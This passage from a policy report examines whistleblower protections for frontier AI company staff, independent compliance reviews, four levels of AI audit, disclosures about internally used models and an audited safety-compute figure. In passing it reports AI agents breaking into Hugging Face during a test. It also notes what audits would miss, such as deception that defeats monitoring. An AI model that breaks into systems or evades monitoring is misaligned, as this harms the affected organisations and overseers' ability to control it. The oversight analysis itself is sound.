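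No federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers yet. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025, with support from both parties. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. It would cover reports of a violation of federal law, a security weakness that might let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. Whistleblowers would need only to "reasonably believe" that the problem fell into one of these categories.

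In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November.

A separate package in the House could change the state laws too. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that combined whistleblower protections with a three-year block on state rules for AI development, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. They later split it into 11 bills. Trahan's office said the package would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress removed SB 53's duties without passing strong staff protections, employees in California would have fewer violations to report. Obernolte hoped for a House vote in December.

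### What Anthropic's listing adds

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) calls Anthropic the first publicly traded frontier AI company, although Alphabet and Meta, which also train frontier models, were already listed.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 now protects Anthropic's staff if they report suspected fraud against shareholders or breaches of SEC rules to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 already applied to private companies, so OpenAI staff could complain to the SEC in 2024. Dodd-Frank lets the SEC pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of large penalties resulting from their information. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) recommends this model for AI. But the Supreme Court ruled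 in 2018 that Dodd-Frank protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC, so an employee who has told only her manager depends on Sarbanes-Oxley.

These laws can cover a safety problem if the company has misled investors about it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Dario Amodei wrote in a message after Anthropic's IPO that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to have confidence in its systems' safety. If an engineer had records showing that managers had shortened an important safety test to meet a launch date, she could report that Anthropic had misled its shareholders. Courts often consider such general promises too vague to count as fraud, so she would have a much stronger case if an annual report falsely claimed that the company had completed the full test.

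A company that honestly discloses a danger hasn't defrauded its investors, however serious the danger is. Anthropic named existential risks to humanity in its prospectus, so an employee who told the SEC only that its models might cause a catastrophe would be reporting something investors could already read.

A stock exchange listing may also make it easier for former staff to speak out. Once any restrictions on early sales end, they can sell vested shares on the exchange without worrying that the company will exclude critics from a private sale, as OpenAI had the power to do.

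### Three situations

The table applies California law to three situations similar to the disputes since 2024.

| Situation | Protected | Not protected | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A former employee criticises the company in public | A report of a violation to the authorities while she still worked there | The public criticism | A report to the authorities after she left |
| An employee warns a manager about rushed tests | The warning, if she reasonably believes the tests broke the law or the company's published framework | A warning about a smaller danger that breaks no law | A warning about a catastrophe, if her role or the size of the danger is in dispute |
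| An employee discusses model design with an outside researcher | A report of a violation or catastrophic danger to the attorney general or a manager | The conversation with the researcher | Whether company policy allowed the conversation |

The former employee has no job to lose, so she may be fairly safe in practice unless she signed an exit agreement like OpenAI's old one or publishes confidential test results. The EU directive might protect her if she first told the authorities and they did nothing.

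The employee in the second situation raises her concern in the way SB 53 is meant to encourage. Suppose she tells her manager that the team cut a two-week test of whether the model helps with bioweapons to three days. If the company promised the full two weeks in its framework, she can report a violation whatever her job is. If the framework doesn't specify a length, she has to be a covered employee and have reasonable cause to believe that the shorter test creates a specific and substantial danger. She may struggle to show this because the company cut short the test that would have measured the danger.

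The third situation resembles Balesni's exchange with Ryan Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning readable. SB 53 would not have protected that conversation, however dangerous the design, because the law doesn't allow reports to outside researchers. Balesni and his colleagues mainly defended themselves on other grounds, denying in a passage quoted by Koch and his co-authors that they had dealt with outsiders "outside the mandates of our jobs". That defence depends on what OpenAI allowed, which company policies and messages could settle without any whistleblower law.

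SB 53 protects neither an employee who discloses a risk to an outside researcher nor the researcher. Bommasani and colleagues, whose report influenced the law, had recommended legal protection for outside evaluators as well as whistleblowers. Lawmakers could add approved evaluators to the list of people to whom staff may report, as long as the evaluators had to keep trade secrets confidential.

### What 30 earlier cases suggest

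Beri and Baker studied 30 whistleblowers to work out how a government office for AI whistleblowers should operate. They chose the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group. They typically spent 90 to 180 minutes researching each case, using interviews, press reports and academic sources. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy.

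Money appeared to motivate eight of the 30 people. Only four used a legal process that could have rewarded them, so the sample can't show how many people would come forward if rewards were widely available. Beri and Baker rely more on economic research and a review of experiments, which found that rewards make people more likely to report. At least 26 of the 30 seemed to have a moral motive. Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, was the only one who may have acted just for money.

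Beri and Baker suggest that AI whistleblowers may need more than the 10 to 30 percent of collected penalties that the SEC pays, because they could give up very lucrative careers. SB 53 offers no reward, and its penalties are too small to fund a generous one. Even 30 percent of the maximum penalty for one violation would be $300,000, far less than Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI.

Rewards could also attract false reports. Beri and Baker reply that false reports do harm mainly when they succeed, because companies have less reason to obey a law if they expect to be fined anyway. An office that pays rewards therefore needs enough staff to check the reports. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. According to one 2023 account, only 30 to 50 employees sorted its tips.

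Only four of the 30 whistleblowers tried to stay anonymous. All four succeeded at first, but two later lost their anonymity. People who stay anonymous are less likely to appear on a list of famous cases, so Beri and Baker don't conclude from the low number that whistleblowers dislike anonymity. They recommend anonymous reporting because 57 to 67 percent of the sample suffered retaliation, a range that reflects cases with missing information.

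They also recommend an advice service to help people decide whether they have reasonable cause to report. They did not compare whistleblowers who received advice with those who didn't. They based the recommendation partly on their impression that many whistleblowers were too distressed to make good decisions, and cited another study in which 13 of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers reported stress-related health problems. Such a service makes sense for AI staff even without stronger evidence, because few engineers could work out alone whether they are covered employees under SB 53.

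The sample contains only well-known people whose reports had some effect, so it can't show how they differ from people who failed or kept quiet. It may also exaggerate retaliation, because a dismissal makes a better news story. At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers understood the general nature and scope of the wrongdoing, whereas an AI researcher may have only a forecast of what a model could do. The median organisation in the study had about 38,000 employees, and a company can identify an anonymous critic much more easily in a safety team of 20.

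Whistleblowers' tendency to turn to outside recipients over time is more likely to apply to AI companies. Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone outside their organisation, and at least 83 percent had done so by their last report. A separate study of British whistleblowers found the same tendency. An AI employee who reported to the attorney general could keep her protection under SB 53, but she would lose it if she then went to a newspaper.

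### Dangers that break no law

The Right to Warn letter raised concerns about risks that weren't yet illegal. SB 53 covers some of them, but its definition specifies only how large a possible disaster must be, not how likely.

A model certain to cause an accident that kills 49 people wouldn't meet SB 53's casualty threshold. A model with a 1 percent chance of causing an accident that kills 10,000 would kill 100 people on average, but an employee who reported it couldn't be sure that a court would consider a 1 percent chance "substantial". Her colleagues might put the chance at 0.01 percent or 10 percent, and nobody could show which estimate was right.

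Existing defence law protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger". For an AI project run by the US government, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* extending this protection to people with a "reasonable belief" that their disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. SB 53 and Grassley's bill also refer to reasonable beliefs, but about what the company is doing. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's test, an engineer could justify a report by explaining how it would reduce the risk, even if she couldn't show that the danger was substantial.

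The test would protect more useful warnings, but it sets no minimum for how much a disclosure must reduce the risk. A researcher who thinks the race to build AGI is dangerous might reasonably believe that almost any leak that slows her employer makes the world safer, while a colleague might reasonably believe that the same leak would increase the danger by helping a less careful rival. Judges would find it hard to call either belief unreasonable when experts disagree so widely, so companies couldn't predict which leaks the law would protect.

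These objections are much stronger against publishing confidential information than against reporting it to a regulator. Hastings-Woodhouse was writing mainly about reports within a government project, whose leaders could already see its secrets. If a regulator receives a mistaken warning and keeps it confidential, the main harm is the time spent investigating it. A legislature could therefore apply Hastings-Woodhouse's test to reports made to regulators and require stronger evidence before protecting people who publish.

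The regulator would also need the power to act on what it learned. The Institute for Law & AI finds that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. A covered employee could therefore make a protected report about a lawful but dangerous model, and the attorney general might be unable to act on it.

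## Audits and standard disclosures

A whistleblower law helps outsiders only if an employee notices a danger and decides to report it. Audits and standard disclosures would reveal some of the same information on a schedule, without an employee risking their job. Researchers have proposed several versions since 2025, and a few governments have begun to adopt them.

### Checking a company against its own rules

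Most leading developers publish a safety framework, but outsiders usually can't tell whether staff follow it. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that an independent reviewer check this. When they wrote, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had already promised to commission such reviews. The reviewer would assess only compliance, which is easy if the company has promised very little. Someone else would have to judge whether the framework is good enough.

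Before the review, the company or a hired firm can turn each promise into things a reviewer can observe. Suppose a company promises that its safety case will stay accurate after release. Homewood and colleagues break this promise into five "controls":

- Two named staff members monitor the safety case.
- Engineers on call have a procedure for escalating incidents.
- Product managers have a system for sorting user feedback.
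- The company reviews its list of threats every quarter.
- Staff meet to discuss the safety case after each release.

The reviewer tests a random selection of controls and reports any that the company has not carried out.

Organisation charts and board minutes show who is supposed to be responsible. Approval emails, request tickets and escalation messages show what happened in particular cases. Reviewers can also sit in on meetings, follow a procedure from start to finish or run their own tests of the company's systems. They interview executives about governance, managers about the procedures they run, and other staff about how those procedures work day to day. They may learn more from casual conversations, where staff mention habits nobody has written down.

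A reviewer who could read OpenAI's escalation messages might have found the two employees' emails about poor monitoring months before reporters did. Charts and board minutes alone would probably not have revealed them.

Interviews work only if staff are willing to talk, and Homewood and colleagues list self-censorship among the limits of their proposal. Employees may fear retaliation, doubt that anything will change, or worry that an honest answer would breach a confidentiality agreement. They may also keep quiet to protect their pay, especially if they would all gain financially from a successful launch. Companies could offer anonymous surveys and private interviews, and explain exactly what their confidentiality agreements allow. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo makes a confidential interview almost impossible with anyone the company hasn't approved.

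Reviews can also go wrong because a company's promises are vague. OpenAI's first safety framework described its own risk thresholds as "speculative", so a reviewer could hardly show that the company had misapplied them. Anthropic's framework stated that the company "may" ask outside experts for advice before making certain decisions. Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing such wording with conditions under which the company must consult experts. They also worry about leaks, cost and mistaken results, including cases where a reviewer wants to keep a company as a client and so clears it even though it has broken its own rules.

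Homewood and colleagues describe minimal, intermediate and thorough versions of a review. In the minimal version, a large accounting firm reads charts and minutes, the company announces that a review took place, and no launch has to wait for the result. Outsiders would learn almost nothing from this. In the thorough version, reviewers also examine the models and their monitoring systems. The company publishes a summary and delays certain launches until it has fixed failures in key areas. Homewood and colleagues think leading developers could manage the minimal or intermediate version in a first review.

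### Four levels of audit

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to examine the whole company and judge it against outside standards as well as its own promises. Miles Brundage previously led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team. Several of his co-authors work at METR, Apollo or Transluce, which could gain work if companies adopted the proposal.

They want audits to cover the whole company because an auditor can assess one product correctly and still misjudge the overall risk. For example, a public chatbot may have good safeguards while an internal version of the same model has none and can access far more systems. They divide audits into four levels, with cost estimates that they call very uncertain.

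| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors can use | What they could detect | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model, its chain of thought, some internal documents and a few key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Undisclosed systems and deliberate concealment |
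| 2. Moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's inner workings, samples of training logs, compute records, decision records and staff from several departments | Carelessness, selective use of test results, and broken policies in the areas examined | Problems in other areas, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, decision or relevant employee | Most concealment and large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception that defeats the monitoring itself |
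| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections and several independent audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade detection |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if investment began soon. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol was close to level 1. Its arrangement inside Anthropic goes deeper but falls short of level 3 because METR can't see model architectures.

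At level 2, auditors still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. A good result should therefore reassure someone who suspects carelessness, but it can't do much to reassure someone who suspects the company of lying.

Another of their rules is that auditors who are refused access without a good reason should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can. This would make it much harder for a company to benefit from withholding evidence. Auditors would also state the conditions on which each conclusion depends, such as the model version and its safeguards. If the company changed either significantly, the conclusion would lapse until the auditors had checked again.

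To keep auditors independent, the proposal would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company and require everyone else on the audit to disclose theirs. Auditors would keep audits strictly separate from consulting and avoid depending on one client for much of their income. Other industries often limit a single client to 10 or 15 percent of a firm's yearly fees. Brundage and colleagues think that may be too low for AI, because there are so few frontier developers to audit.

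Under the proposal, people who moved between a developer and an auditor would face a waiting period. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic for METR in 2026, could not lead an audit of Anthropic until his waiting period ended. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, recent employees could do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction. This seems a sensible compromise, since METR has struggled to find enough researchers.

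### Models that staff use internally

SB 53 requires large developers to send California regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but it doesn't specify exactly what the summaries must include. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) lists 15 questions that a developer could answer.

| Subject | What the developer would disclose | Why outsiders need it |
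|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models are related to public ones; their scores on a few tests of AI research skills; their share of the compute used to run models internally; any large differences in ability | To see how fast AI is improving inside the company, and whether it has a dangerous ability that no public model has |
| Use | The tasks the models do; how long they work without human direction; what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how | To estimate how much damage a misbehaving model could do before anyone noticed |
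| Safeguards | The monitoring and other protections in place; how the company tried to defeat them; results of tests for misalignment and for how easily people can monitor the models | To judge whether the protections match the danger |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; rules and reporting channels for staff; the behaviour the company watches for and how it will respond; how it updates its practices; roughly how many people have access, and how senior they are | To find out who is responsible, and whether a few insiders could misuse the models |

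Charnock and colleagues would have a company disclose four things first: what model behaviour would worry it and how it would respond, how its internal and public models differ in ability, what safeguards it has, and what share of training changes experts review. That share would help test Jacob Coxon's claim that people no longer check AI-written code very carefully. The company would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of the models changed significantly. It would publish a summary and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside reviewers.

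Proponents of these reports admit that outsiders could rarely verify them without access to the company's systems. A false answer harms a company only if someone discovers the true one, so the risk that a written report could be used against a developer later is a weaker deterrent than they think. An auditor would have to check at least some of the answers.

The definition is also too narrow because it lists only models that do "privileged" work, such as writing training code or evaluating other models. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, so OpenAI could have argued that the definition did not cover them. A better rule would cover every model that can take actions on the company's systems, including those that staff are still testing. Under that rule, an honest report in June 2026 would have disclosed that OpenAI was running tests without automatic blocking of risky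 activity.

METR had published its own list in June 2025, *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* It covered several areas and included technical questions for developers to answer, according to METR's *Featured Research*. According to an AI-written summary, PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR wanted developers to share more about how they train models and what their internal models can do, even if they never release those models. The summary also reports that METR suggested companies could share some information only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries, and that it was concerned companies would avoid looking for risks they might have to disclose. Charnock and colleagues raise the same concern.

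Evaluators have also begun to standardise how they work. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes two standards that METR staff helped write. STREAM, which then focused on chemical and biological weapons, sets out what companies should publish to show that their tests were rigorous. AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluators. Brundage and colleagues note that it requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company.

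### What governments have adopted

Illinois's yearly audits of large frontier developers are due to start in 2028. The developer writes the safety framework and hires the auditor, so it has some influence over both the standard and who applies it. Official recognition under California's SB 813 could help a customer or regulator tell a serious auditor from a poor one, but it doesn't create any audits by itself.

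Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to undergo independent evaluation when they can find a qualified evaluator. Brundage and colleagues point out that signing is voluntary and that Meta had not signed by January 2026.

The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 is even weaker, because it doesn't specify how evaluators should work. A company could commission the cheapest kind of compliance review and plausibly claim to have kept its commitment.

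Congress could also undo the strongest of these measures. If it passes the House package without an audit requirement, federal rules could replace the Illinois law and cancel its audits before the first one takes place.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments could start by requiring an audit before they buy AI for health or defence. A government can do this without regulating the whole industry, but the requirement would have no influence over a developer that doesn't sell to the state.

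### A yearly figure for safety compute

Outsiders could not check OpenAI's 20 percent pledge because the company never defined the total, the period or the work that counted. An audited yearly figure could have settled much of the dispute.

Charnock and colleagues' question about compute is a useful starting point, because it specifies a period and possible units. They ask for an average over the month before publication, measured in calculations, chip-hours or tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes). For a safety budget, a company could prepare for a single month and choose the most flattering unit. A stricter report would follow these rules:

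1. The unit is the chip-hour, adjusted so that an hour on a faster chip counts for more.
2. The denominator is all the compute the company used that year, whether owned or rented. Compute used to serve customers appears on a separate line.
3. Safety compute covers projects whose main purpose is to study or reduce the risks of the company's models. The company lists these projects in advance, and reports work that also improves its products separately.
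4. The report covers a calendar year and gives a figure for each quarter, so that outsiders can see if most of the compute arrived at the end.
5. The company also reports how much compute its safety teams requested and what share it granted.

Suppose a company uses 1,000 units of compute in a year, 600 for customers and 400 for research and development. It uses 20 units for safety projects and 30 for projects that serve both safety and products. The company could claim that safety receives 2 percent by counting only the safety projects and dividing by total compute. It could also claim 12.5 percent by adding the mixed projects and dividing by research and development compute alone. If the company publishes all these figures, readers can do either calculation themselves.

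An auditor would compare the total with invoices from cloud providers and with logs from the software that assigns jobs to chips. She would then take a random sample of the jobs labelled as safety work and ask the people who ran those jobs what they were for. She would also ask the heads of the safety teams whether they received the reported amounts.

Brundage and colleagues include compute records in a level 2 audit, but warn that compute is technically difficult to track and that auditors at lower levels will probably have to take some claims about it on trust. A level 2 auditor could find mislabelled jobs in her sample, but only a level 3 auditor could be confident that the company had not inflated the safety share by leaving a large training run out of the total.

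If the company wants to keep its total compute secret, it could publish percentages. But when a pledge has a fixed baseline, as OpenAI's does, percentages can still reveal how much the company's compute has grown. For example, if it reports that safety work received 10 percent of its 2023 compute and 2 percent of its current compute, a rival can work out that the total has grown fivefold. To avoid this, the company could publish only the current percentage and let the auditor state whether it is on schedule to fulfil the pledge.

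If OpenAI had published a report for 2023 by March 2024, outsiders would have seen figures for the Superalignment team's first two quarters while the team still existed. Those quarterly figures would have helped show whether the compute shortage began before the board crisis in November 2023, a point on which Fortune's sources disagreed. Outsiders could also have used the record of requests to check the sources' claim that managers routinely refused the team more compute.

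The figure would not measure the quality of the research. It would also give managers a reason to label product work as safety work. Advance project lists and the auditor's sample would limit this, but some projects would still be hard to classify.

### Cost, secrecy and who pays the auditor

Large developers can afford these audits. A level 2 audit at $1 million would cost 0.2 percent of $500 million, the annual revenue at which California treats a developer as large. Interviews and legal checks would also take up staff time, which would be a heavier burden for a small developer. A shortage of auditors is a bigger obstacle for the industry. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised organisations probably had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI evaluation. They suggest training academic researchers to do some of the work.

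Secrecy is a more serious objection, because every additional reviewer could leak or steal information. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case they describe, someone at Amazon Web Services found a weakness during a compliance review and later exploited it to reach Capital One's banking data. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

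Companies can reduce the risk of leaks by having auditors read documents on site, dividing sensitive material among them and logging every file they open. Some researchers have tested secure computing environments that protect both the model and the auditor's tests, but so far only with small systems that companies don't use in their products. Secrecy is a much weaker objection to auditing the compute figure, because an auditor can add up chip-hours without seeing a model's weights or learning how it works.

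Financial auditing shows the danger of letting companies pay their auditors. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for audits and $27 million for consulting before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Andersen had a strong reason to keep Enron happy, and it was auditing some of its own advice. In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, Congress later restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to companies they audited, but auditors still depended on large clients for fees.

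Brundage and colleagues discuss paying auditors through insurers, regulators or an industry levy instead, but they found little evidence on which works best. Illinois could reduce the conflict before 2028 by choosing each auditor from an approved list and billing the developer.

The Boeing 737 MAX illustrates the risk of letting a manufacturer check its own product. Boeing itself certified 96 percent of the airliner's parts, according to figures that Brundage and colleagues cite. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator's interests, but in internal surveys 39 percent reported "undue pressure" from management and 29 percent feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

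Even independent auditors can follow procedures without paying enough attention to larger problems. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the US, has repeatedly found auditors doing this. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could also ask a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access and see whether the conclusions match. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to widen an investigation when they find something unexpected. OpenAI's agreement for the Hugging Face investigation largely prevented this.

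Financial auditors also have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud, although the public often expects them to. An AI auditor who samples records has the same difficulty, because a company that wants to hide a training run will leave it out of the records. Brundage and colleagues therefore regard whistleblower protection as a complement to audits. For their highest level of audit, they propose bounties for staff who reveal compute that the company has not accounted for.
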